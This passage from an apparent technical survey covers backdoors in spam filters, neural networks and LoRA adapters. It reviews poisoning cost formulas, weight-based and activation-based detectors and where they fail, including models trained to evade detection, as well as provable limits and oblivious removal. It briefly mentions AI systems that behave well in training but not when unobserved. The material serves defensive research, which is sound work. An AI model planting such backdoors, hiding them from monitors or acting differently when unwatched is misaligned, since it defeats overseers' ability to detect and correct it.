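The honest limit survives in a modified form. If training minimises the average logistic loss plus the squared penalty on both the read-out and the embeddings, setting the gradient for one embedding to zero gives

|w·E| < ‖w‖²q/λ,

where q is the average share of an email's words that the word makes up. If "zindrel" occurs once in 20 of 100,000 emails, each 200 words long, q is 0.000001. With λ = 0.0001 and a read-out of length 10, its effective weight must be below 1 in size. In practice, training often starts from embeddings that someone else supplied and stops before the minimum, and then the limit does not apply.

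### Feature hashing

Some filters use a fixed formula, called a hash function, instead of storing a vocabulary. The function assigns every possible word to one of, say, 65,536 buckets, and all words in a bucket share a weight, so the model stays the same size however many new words appear.

The score is still linear, but its features are buckets instead of words. With 50,000 words in use, about 53% of them share a bucket with at least one other word. Suppose "zindrel" shares one with "agenda", which occurs in 1% of emails. The bucket's activation rate is then about 1%, and with λ = 0.0001 its honest limit is about 100, compared with 2 for "zindrel" alone. A weight of −6 is within the bucket's limit, so it no longer proves anything. The auditor cannot attribute the weight to either word, and setting it to zero removes the effect of both.

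Sharing also restricts the attacker, because a planted −6 lowers the score of all spam that mentions an agenda. But it increases the number of natural triggers. If honest training gives "agenda" a weight of −2, "zindrel" has that weight too, even if nobody has ever used the word in an email.

About 47% of the buckets contain none of the 50,000 words. Honest training with a penalty leaves their weights at zero, so a large weight there is as suspicious as one on a word that never occurs. Adding buckets brings the filter closer to one weight per word. With a million buckets, only about 5% of words share a bucket with another word.

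### Nonlinear encoders

A neural network applies a nonlinear function between its layers. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a unit in the encoder computes

max(0, z + q − 1),

where z is 1 if the email contains "zindrel" and q is 1 if it contains "quorvex", another made-up word. The unit's output is zero unless both words are present. If its weight in the read-out is −6, either word alone does nothing, but the two together lower the score by six points.

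An auditor can get a list of effective weights for a particular email by measuring how its score responds to a tiny change in each input feature. On ordinary mail, though, the effective weights of both words are zero. The effective weights also differ from email to email, so the auditor has no single list to sort.

In a network this small, the auditor could read the weights of each unit. In a large one, many units contribute to each computation, and a backdoor may not have its own unit. A weight's position in the file doesn't show what the weight does either, because reordering the units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output the same.

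### The cost of a backdoor when features are learned

Learned features can also make a backdoor cheaper to plant. Seddik and Seddik show this by adding one trainable feature to the linear classifier on two bell-shaped clusters:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

This "quadratic neuron" measures the input along a direction u, squares the result and multiplies it by half the curvature β. With β fixed at zero, the neuron is a linear classifier and represents a model with fixed features. For learned features, Seddik and Seddik set u to the direction that responds most to the trigger relative to clean variation, and fit w, β and c by least squares.

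Without poison, β is zero, because the two clusters are mirror images and the squared feature doesn't help to tell them apart. Let π be the poisoned share of the attacked class, A the trigger's size in clean standard deviations, and S the distance from each cluster's centre to the midpoint, in the same units. If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes and π is small, poisoning changes the curvature to about

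β = −π(1 + 2S²)A² / (2(1 + S²)).

On a triggered input, the squared feature is about A², so the curvature contributes an amount proportional to πA⁴. The linear weights contribute only an amount proportional to πA². With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the attack success rates for small π and large A are

- Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × πA²/(πA² + 2)) with fixed features
- Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × πA⁴/(πA⁴ + 4)) with learned features.

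To keep the success rate constant as π falls, the attacker has to keep πA² constant with fixed features and πA⁴ constant with learned ones. The required trigger strength A therefore grows as π^(−1/2) in the first case and as π^(−1/4) in the second. The table applies these formulas to an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against a classifier with 93.3% clean accuracy.

| Poisoned share of the attacked class | Trigger size needed, fixed features | Trigger size needed, learned features |
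|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 10.6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

An auditor who used the linear formula would overestimate the necessary trigger about fourfold at 1% poison and thirteenfold at 0.01%. As with fixed features, clean accuracy is unchanged to first order in π, so the auditor can't use it to detect the attack. When poison is scarce, the attack's success rate can approach the same maximum as with fixed features, about 98.5% in this example.

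Seddik and Seddik tested the formulas with pairs of image classes from three collections, including threes and eights from MNIST. On that pair, with 1% poison and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it. The measured trigger strengths followed the two power laws closely. However, the researchers trained the models on simulated data rather than actual images. They estimated the mean and covariance of each pair of classes and drew 10,000 training points from bell-shaped distributions with those values, so we can learn little from the agreement about how real images depart from the theory.

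The choice of u is another idealisation. When Seddik and Seddik trained u along with everything else, its response to the trigger reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum. This is enough for the law that allows a weaker trigger to apply, because the threshold is about π^(1/4) of the maximum, or 32% at 1% poison. If u were fixed at random, its response would usually fall below that threshold in high dimensions, and the model would behave like a linear one. In a separate experiment, a neural network that learned its features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction than the same network with nearly fixed features.

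The theory covers one neuron trained with squared loss on unlimited data. Seddik and Seddik also offer it as an explanation for Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly depends on the size of its training set. It explains this only partly, because the quadratic neuron needs a trigger 3.2 times as strong if the data grow a hundredfold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same.

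In this small model an inspector could still find the backdoor, because honest training gives β = 0 and u reveals the trigger. But real classes differ in more than their means, so an honest model would usually have some curvature too. The trace also fades as the trigger gets stronger, with β shrinking as 1/A² for very large A. Flynn and colleagues found the same fading in linear models.

### Outliers in the last layer

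For a linear filter, the auditor can derive how large a weight could be if the filter were trained without a hidden trigger. Large networks have no such formula, so tests of their weights compare parts of a network with each other or with other networks.

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) uses only the read-out, which has one row of weights for each class. Its input features come from a ReLU, so they are never negative. During training, each example increases the weights in the row for its label and reduces those in the other rows, in proportion to the example's features. Poisoned examples come from many classes but all have the target label, so the target row should end up with an unusually high average weight.

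The test divides the gap between the highest and second-highest row averages by the full range of averages. It needs no data or other models. It can't work for a two-class network with two rows, because the ratio is then always 1.

Fields and colleagues tried it on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI, the US programme that Reese and colleagues describe. When the triggers were small coloured polygons, one threshold missed 4.5% of backdoored models and flagged 1.8% of clean ones. Triggers that applied a photo filter to the whole image were harder to detect. For these, a threshold that flagged 9% of clean models missed 16.3% of backdoored ones. The paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% for roughly this threshold, which conflicts with its table of error rates.

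The signature also appeared with an attack that builds its trigger from a trained network. The target row clearly stood out in face and speech recognition, but the test failed on a network that estimates age. The attack raised the target row's average there too, but from an unusually low starting value. Comparing the network with a clean copy would have revealed the increase. When Fields and colleagues trained models to evade the test, the target row no longer stood out, though clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8%.

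Other simple statistics can fail completely. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared the average size of the weight matrices in clean and backdoored TrojAI image classifiers. The two groups overlapped so much that this average distinguished them no better than chance. A classifier that used the size of each matrix separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights contained some information about the backdoor, but the backdoored models did not have generally larger weights.

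### Detectors trained on the weights of other models

Huster and colleagues treated each model as an example and each of its weights as a feature. If all the models started from the same public model, the researchers first subtracted that model's weights from each one. They then chose the 1,000 weights that best separated clean from backdoored models and trained a logistic regression on them. The method generally needs about 50 labelled models with the same architecture.

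Reese and colleagues describe a related detector that uses summary statistics, such as the mean, extremes and singular values of each layer. The table compares the two by AUROC, this time for ranking backdoored models above clean ones. Each TrojAI round used a new set of models.

| TrojAI round | Task | Individual weights (Huster and colleagues) | Summary statistics (Reese and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
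| 13 | finding objects in images | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 14 | reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15 | language | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 16 | reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 |

In round 13, the test models had different triggers and a different data distribution from the models available for training the detector. Huster and colleagues' classifier was also overconfident in that round. Its average logarithmic loss was 1.14, while predicting 50% every time would have given 0.69. The best competing method reached an AUROC of 0.93. Summary statistics also did poorly in one of three malware rounds, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.99 in the other two.

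A new trigger alone does not always cause such a failure. Huster and colleagues trained small clothing classifiers with two kinds of trigger, built a detector from models with one kind and tested it on models with the other. AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00 when they first sorted the weights within each layer, and between 0.45 and 0.63 when they did not. These networks had started from random weights, so units with the same role could end up in different positions. In networks fine-tuned from a common starting point, the positions already corresponded, and sorting tended to make detection slightly worse.

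Reese and colleagues found that backdoors were harder to detect in larger models when the data and trigger type stayed the same. They suggest that when a network has far more capacity than its task requires, the backdoor can spread over many subtle changes, much like a trigger spread over many small weights in a linear model. They also warn that larger models have more features to learn from, so the detector needs more labelled models, and that different architectures are not strictly comparable.

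An AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms to expect at a particular threshold. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) reports detection rates for a detector based on five statistics per layer. On 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, the detector flagged 69% of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones.

Yan and colleagues then varied how intensively the attacker trained on the poisoned data. For hate speech classifiers, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0% in the worst case. They had trained the detector on 100 models made with typical settings, and the new models' weight statistics lay outside the range it had learned. Good benchmark results therefore don't guarantee that a detector will find backdoors planted under other conditions.

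### What fine-tuning changed

When a language model is a fine-tuned version of a public base model, as many are, an auditor can subtract the base model's weights and inspect only the changes. This removes most of the network's ordinary weights, but it leaves the changes from honest fine-tuning mixed with those from any backdoor. A backdoor is defined by comparison with an honest model, which would already include the honest fine-tuning.

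In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) calculated the top 20 singular vectors of the weight changes in each of two matrices per layer. These are the directions in which fine-tuning altered a layer's output most. While the model runs, their monitor compares its internal activations with each direction and flags an input if the similarity falls outside the range of all earlier inputs.

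The method needs the base model and a stream of normal traffic, but no labelled models. False alarms become rarer over time because the chance that the nth normal input sets a new maximum or minimum in a given direction is 2/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after 100,000 inputs the false alarm rate is at most about 2.6%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and fine-tuning method. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of responses to triggered prompts. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, although the paper's summary gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine. The false alarm rate was at most 0.7% in all nine. They attribute the 67% result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal traffic, and report a much better result with other words. As in the spam filter, a trigger was harder to detect when its parts were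 common in clean data.

Detection held up across different ways of planting the backdoor, including full fine-tuning and poisoned human feedback. But the monitor catches a trigger only when someone uses it, so an auditor who runs it on ordinary conversations before release will miss any backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in them. When Zhong and Raghunathan used the fine-tuned weights alone, without the base model, results ranged from perfect to nearly random.

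### Adapters

People often share fine-tuning changes without the base model, in a small file called a LoRA adapter. The adapter stores the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, and their shared dimension is the adapter's rank.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, described each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each of four matrices in one layer. The five numbers measure the overall size of the adapter's change to the matrix, its largest singular value, how concentrated its singular values are (two measures), and whether its entries include unusually extreme values. For each of three base models, they trained a logistic regression on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each regression then classified 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters without error.

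With 50 clean adapters per base model, zero false alarms is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%, which would matter to a repository that screens thousands of adapters. The test adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger and the same range of poison fractions as the training adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers who know about it. They also needed a separate detector for each base model because the most informative statistic differed from model to model.

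*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports a similarly perfect result that did not transfer. The adapters turned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters into a detector of malicious prompts. Lelle measured how much the size of the weight changes varied between parts of the network, and this measure was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones. Such a complete separation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but four clean adapters are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, because zero false alarms out of four is consistent with a true rate of about 50%.

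On a related base model with 7 billion parameters, AUROC for the same statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.65, because the random seed affected the weights more than the poison did. On a model from another family, it was 0.56, though other measures of size still separated that model's six adapters perfectly. Lelle's threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's settings file, but calibrating for it requires clean adapters of each rank. The weight-based test for language models had a similar problem when it gave false alarms at an unusual learning rate.

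The two adapter studies also differ on which statistics best reveal a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the concentration of the singular values more informative than the size of the change. In Lelle's main experiment, measures of size did best, and measures of concentration varied widely. The entropy of the singular values reached an AUROC of up to 0.92, while several other concentration measures were close to chance, between 0.52 and 0.64. The studies used different tasks, triggers and layers, so neither ranking seems safe to generalize.

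### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The auditor then has a list of features again. Each feature has a direction in the model's activations, and multiplying that direction by the read-out gives the feature's effective weight, as with word embeddings. The feature contributes this weight times its activation to the score.

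Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used such features in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* to compare a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger. For each of three kinds of trigger, they examined the 60 features that contributed most to a backdoor in a news classifier. When the poisoned examples had false labels, between 27 and 35 of the 60 were active mainly when the poisoned model's input contained the trigger. One of these had an average activation of 14.1 in that case and 0.5 or less in the other three combinations of model and input. Such features fit the original claim about weight on rarely active features.

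When the attacker kept the correct labels, only 10 to 16 features were of this kind. Another 23 to 26 were already active on ordinary inputs or did not respond in a clearly separate way, compared with 9 to 13 when the labels were false. One of these mixed features had an average activation of about 28 on ordinary inputs and 53 when the trigger was present. This resembles the invoice example, where a trigger acts through a feature that the model also needs for ordinary inputs.

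The comparison requires the trigger and a clean copy of the model, which an auditor rarely has. Zeng and colleagues therefore also selected features whose activations differed from those on a small clean sample, and reset them to the values in a reference model. Attacks then succeeded at most 15.4% of the time when the reference was a clean fine-tuned model, and at most 28.2% when it was only the public base model. These are the lowest rates the researchers could reach without losing much clean accuracy, so a defender who can't measure attack success might do worse. Zeng and colleagues do not report how often the method would identify a backdoored model or wrongly flag a clean one.

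The auditor also depends on what the autoencoder has learned. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an autoencoder trained on data with hardly any triggered inputs may have no feature for the backdoor.

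## Guarantees that do not depend on finding the trigger in the weights

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that for certain models with a linear read-out over random features, no efficient audit of the parameters can detect a backdoor. Their proof assumes that a computational problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is hard to solve.

An undetectable backdoor is not necessarily powerful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone who knows nothing about the 2022 backdoor can efficiently find changes to the input that work better. An auditor could therefore miss the backdoor and still find that the model is easy to fool, much as with triggers spread over many small weights. Bogdanov and colleagues also built a backdoor that no efficient attacker can match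 and that is hardly detectable even with unlimited computing power. However, this backdoor does the opposite of a trigger, making large changes to an input that leave the model's output almost the same.

The lattice results Anthropic announced in November 2026 do not affect the 2022 theorem. They include a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, which have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). The theorem relies on unstructured lattices, which lack those properties. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for their security.

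### Judging one input at a time

The 2022 theorem applies to an auditor who has to judge a model without seeing a triggered input. Christiano and colleagues give the defender a different task, which is to judge a single input when it arrives, such as an email that the filter is about to deliver. Their definition of a backdoor comes from this game:

1. The attacker chooses how ordinary inputs are distributed and picks an original model from an agreed class, such as all linear classifiers.
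2. Chance picks the trigger from the ordinary inputs.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and picks an altered model from the same class. The altered model must disagree with the original on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original model with a random ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input.

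The defender wins by accepting an ordinary input or rejecting a trigger, so random guessing wins half the time. The defender can read the whole model and draw unlimited ordinary inputs, but has no true labels and receives only one of the two models. The attacker knows the defender's method.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the best win rate a defender can guarantee, which they call the confidence, is

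1 − Θ(VC·ε),

or one half if that is larger. Θ stands for a constant factor, which their proof puts between about 1/2 and 15. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. For example, two inputs have four possible labellings. If the class contains a model for each of the four, its VC dimension is at least 2.

A large VC dimension helps the attacker. Suppose it is 101 and ε is 0.001. The attacker finds 101 inputs that the models can label in every possible combination, gives 100 of them a probability of 0.001 each and gives the last one the remaining 0.9. The original model labels the 100 rare inputs at random. In 10% of games the trigger is one of these rare inputs, and the attacker switches to a model that differs only on that input. The new model's labels look just as random, so the defender can only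 guess in those games and wins at most 95% of all games.

### Detection by voting

To recognise a trigger, the defender has to work out what the original model would have answered. Christiano and colleagues do this using the suspect model's own answers to other inputs:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) ordinary inputs and record the suspect model's answers.
2. From these answers alone, predict the answer for the input under test.
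3. Repeat both steps many times with fresh inputs.
4. Reject the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the model's actual answer.

The altered model disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs, so a sample of 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one where they disagree. Most samples therefore contain only answers the original model would have given, and the backdoor has no influence on predictions made from them. Larger samples would make each prediction more accurate but would be more likely to include altered answers.

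Christiano and colleagues make the predictions with a method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. After m − 1 examples, it errs on a random input with probability at most VC/m. The vote fails with probability at most 2VC/m on an ordinary input and 4VC/m on a trigger, plus a term that falls to 1% after about 920 repetitions. The average of 2VC/m and 4VC/m is 3VC/m, which is less than 15·VC·ε because m is greater than 1/(5ε).

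The prediction method takes exponential time. For linear classifiers, the defender can instead use an efficient learning algorithm such as linear programming, though the guarantee may then require a smaller ε. Richer classes may have no efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing for logical circuits of moderate size.

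### What sparsity buys

A linear classifier with d features has a VC dimension of d + 1. The dimension is at least d + 1 because the classifier can assign any combination of labels to an empty email and d emails that each contain a single, different word. The constant b decides the empty email's label, and each word's weight can then give that word's email either label. The dimension is no larger because any d + 2 points can be divided into two groups that no linear classifier can separate.

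With a vocabulary of a million words, the VC dimension is 1,000,001. If ε is one in a million, an attacker who controls the distribution of inputs can reduce the defender to guessing.

Now suppose the filter may have at most s nonzero weights. Its VC dimension is then of the order of s·log(d/s), which one can show for s = 20 by counting labellings. There are about 2^338 ways to choose 20 words from a million. Each choice gives a class of linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 21, which can label N emails in at most (eN/21)^21 ways. Together, all the 20-word filters can produce at most

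2^338 × (eN/21)^21

labellings. They would need 2^N to label the emails in every way, which is impossible if N is above 461.

The VC dimension is also at least 300. To show this, we can divide the vocabulary into 20 groups of 50,000 words and construct 15 artificial emails for each group. Fifteen emails have 2^15, or 32,768, possible labellings, so each group has enough words to assign a different one to every labelling. We put each assigned word in exactly the emails that its labelling marks as spam. A filter can then produce any labelling of the 300 emails by using one word from each group.

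| | Any number of nonzero weights | At most 20 nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 1,000,001 | between 300 and 461 |
| Largest ε with a guaranteed win rate of 95% | about 1 in 300 million | about 1 in 140,000 |
| Guaranteed win rate if ε is 1 in a million | 50% | 99.3% |

The limit of 20 weights therefore allows an ε about 2,000 times as large for the same guarantee.

Even this may not cover the weight of −6 on "zindrel". If the word occurs in 0.02% of ordinary mail, ε could be as high as 0.0002. The theorem then guarantees a win rate no better than guessing, and no method could guarantee one above about 97% for every distribution of inputs.

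The method also needs a lot of data and computation. If ε is one in a million, each vote needs about 200,000 emails, so 920 votes need 184 million, although nobody has to label them. The defender must then find 20-word filters that fit the samples, and there are far too many sets of 20 words to try them all. Linear programming without the limit on nonzero weights is fast, but it loses the benefit of sparsity. Penalizing the weights' absolute values often finds a sparse filter quickly, but without the same guarantee.

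### Words the attacker chooses

The theorem applies only when the trigger is chosen at random from ordinary inputs, so it does not cover a spammer who makes up a word that ordinary mail never contains.

To show why they need the assumption, Christiano and colleagues use a class with a VC dimension of only 1, in which each model outputs 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knows the trigger before choosing the original model, they can make the trigger that model's special input and give the altered model a different one at random. Whichever model the defender receives, its special input is random and independent of the input under test, so the defender can only guess.

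Rare words create a similar problem. If two filters differ only in the weight of a word that ordinary mail never contains, they give the same answers on all ordinary mail, so those answers can't be used to tell which filter is the original.

Voting might still catch a scam containing "zindrel". The sampled emails would not contain the word, so a learner that penalises large weights would give it zero weight and label the scam "spam". The suspect filter labels it "not spam", and the defender rejects the email because the two disagree. But the defender would reject a clinic's yearly order for an unusual drug for the same reason. The theorem limits such mistakes only on average over ordinary mail, and one order a year hardly affects that average.

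The company could also hold back every email that contains an unfamiliar word. This would stop emails containing "zindrel", along with many that contain new names, order numbers or misspellings. It would miss a scam that contains "Kong" without "Hong", because both words are familiar.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption also weakens the analogy that led them to study backdoors. They worry about AI systems that cooperate during training but stop when they no longer detect signs of training. The inputs on which such a system misbehaves need not be random.

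### Checking how the model reached its answer

A defender can also examine how a model computed its output on the input being tested, without running the model on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence. They give one for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and assume that every combination of answers is equally likely.

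The altered tree can disagree with the original on only very few inputs, so the trigger must follow a long path of questions in at least one of the two trees. The original tree has a limited number of paths, so a random input is unlikely to follow a very long one. The defender rejects any input that follows an unusually long path in the tree under test. This check takes no longer than classifying the input once. A backdoor at the end of a long path resembles a large weight on a rare feature, because few inputs reach it.

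Other models can hide a backdoor without any rarely active part. Thomas Read found an example among logical formulas built from AND and OR gates. The altered formula disagrees with the original on only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. Yet each gate receives every combination of incoming values with probability at least 1/8, so a search for rare activity at single gates finds nothing. If the defender rewrites the altered formula in an equivalent, simpler form, the new version contains a part that is active with probability only 1/2^(n−1).

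This form of concealment does not work for a linear score if every combination of features can occur. Only one set of weights and one constant give that score, so the attacker can't write it in a different way.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company may be able to avoid a backdoor's effect even if it cannot detect the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this. The company runs the suspect model on random inputs and calculates the answer it needs from those outputs, instead of using the model's output for the original input. This works only if the true answers follow a known kind of pattern, such as a nearly linear one.

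The simplest version replaces f(x) with

f(x + r) − f(r),

where r is random. If f is linear and has no constant term, the result is exactly f(x).

Suppose a program should multiply a number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keep the last two digits. For 37 the correct answer is 59, but an attacker has made the program answer 0. The user draws r = 85 and calculates 37 + 85 = 122, which wraps around to 22. The program correctly answers 54 for 22 and 95 for 85. The user subtracts 95 from 54 and gets −41, which wraps around to 59, the correct answer for 37.

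Only r = 0 and r = 37 lead the user to ask about 37, so the other 98 of the 100 possible values of r give the correct answer. Each of r and x + r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever x the attacker has targeted. If the program were wrong on 10% of inputs, both answers would be right at least 80% of the time, and the user could repeat the calculation with new values of r and take the most common result.

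Most models' inputs do not wrap around. If a model estimates house prices for floor areas between 50 and 250 square metres, x + r can fall outside that range. Even when it falls inside, its distribution depends on x, so an attacker who chooses x can corrupt the answers where x + r is likely to land. For such models, Goldwasser and colleagues use random points on a line:

1. Pick a random point from the whole range of possible inputs.
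2. Draw a line from the input in question through this point to the edge of the range.
3. Pick another point on the line, using probabilities that make this point, taken by itself, equally likely to fall anywhere in the range.
4. Ask the model about both points and extend the straight line through its answers back to the original input.
5. Repeat this many times, leave out pairs of points that are too close together, and take the median.

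Suppose a house costs 50,000 dollars plus 1,000 dollars per square metre, but the model gives a false price for houses of exactly 137 square metres. A user who wants the price of a 137-square-metre house asks about two other sizes instead, and happens to pick 187 and 237 square metres. The model answers 237,000 and 287,000 dollars, so the price changes by 50,000 dollars over 50 square metres. Since 137 is 50 less than 187, the user subtracts 50,000 from the lower price and gets the correct 187,000.

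A common defence against small changes to an input runs the model on many nearby points. An attacker who plants a backdoor can corrupt the outputs at all of those points with little effect on overall accuracy. With the line method, the attacker could corrupt the outputs at most of the points only by corrupting most of the model's outputs.

### Conditions for removal

The line method requires inputs to be spread evenly over a convex region. To keep the final error within δ when there are n features, the true values must be within δ/(20n) of a linear function for at least 99% of inputs, and the model must match the true values equally well. The company can check the model's accuracy on a small labelled sample, but the even spread and the near-linear pattern are assumptions of the guarantee.

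The model must be very accurate because the method magnifies its errors. With 100 features, the two points are typically only about 1% of the line's length apart, and both are usually far from the input. Small errors in the model's answers therefore grow about a hundredfold. The method can guarantee a price within 1,000 dollars only if the model is accurate to within 50 cents on 99% of inputs. If the true values contain only harmless random noise, Goldwasser and colleagues can use some labelled data to reduce the growth in error and remove any systematic bias. They also extend the method to polynomial curves, although errors then grow much faster.

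In return, the basic method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries it needs does not depend on the number of features. Training a new linear model would require at least about as many examples as features.

The method does not help if the tampered model is itself linear. A filter with a weight of −6 on "zindrel" has that weight at every point, so both the random shifts and the lines reproduce it exactly. This does not contradict the theorem, which requires inputs spread evenly over a convex region and mostly accurate scores. Real mail fails the first condition because "zindrel" is almost always absent. If inputs were spread evenly, the "zindrel" feature would vary from input to input, and the weight would make most scores too inaccurate to meet the second. The method is more useful for a neural network that performs a nearly linear task and could hide false answers at isolated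 points.

For yes-or-no features, Goldwasser and colleagues instead use the suspect model to find which combinations of features matter, then build a new model by estimating the importance of each combination from fresh labelled data. If the suspect model is accurate enough, it yields the same list of combinations whatever the attacker did, so the new model almost certainly doesn't inherit the backdoor.

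The required accuracy depends heavily on sparsity. For a classifier with five nonzero weights, the suspect model and the true labels may each disagree with the ideal classifier on only about one input in 37,000. With 20 nonzero weights, the guarantee can require fewer than one disagreement in 40 trillion. The theorem also assumes that all combinations of features are equally common, which is far from true of words in email.

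A company could still use this idea for a 20-word spam filter by keeping the list of words and fitting new weights on trusted mail. Fitting 20 weights would take far less labelled mail than training a new filter with a million words. If "zindrel" never occurs in the trusted mail, training with a penalty on the weights gives it a weight of zero, even if nobody suspected the word.
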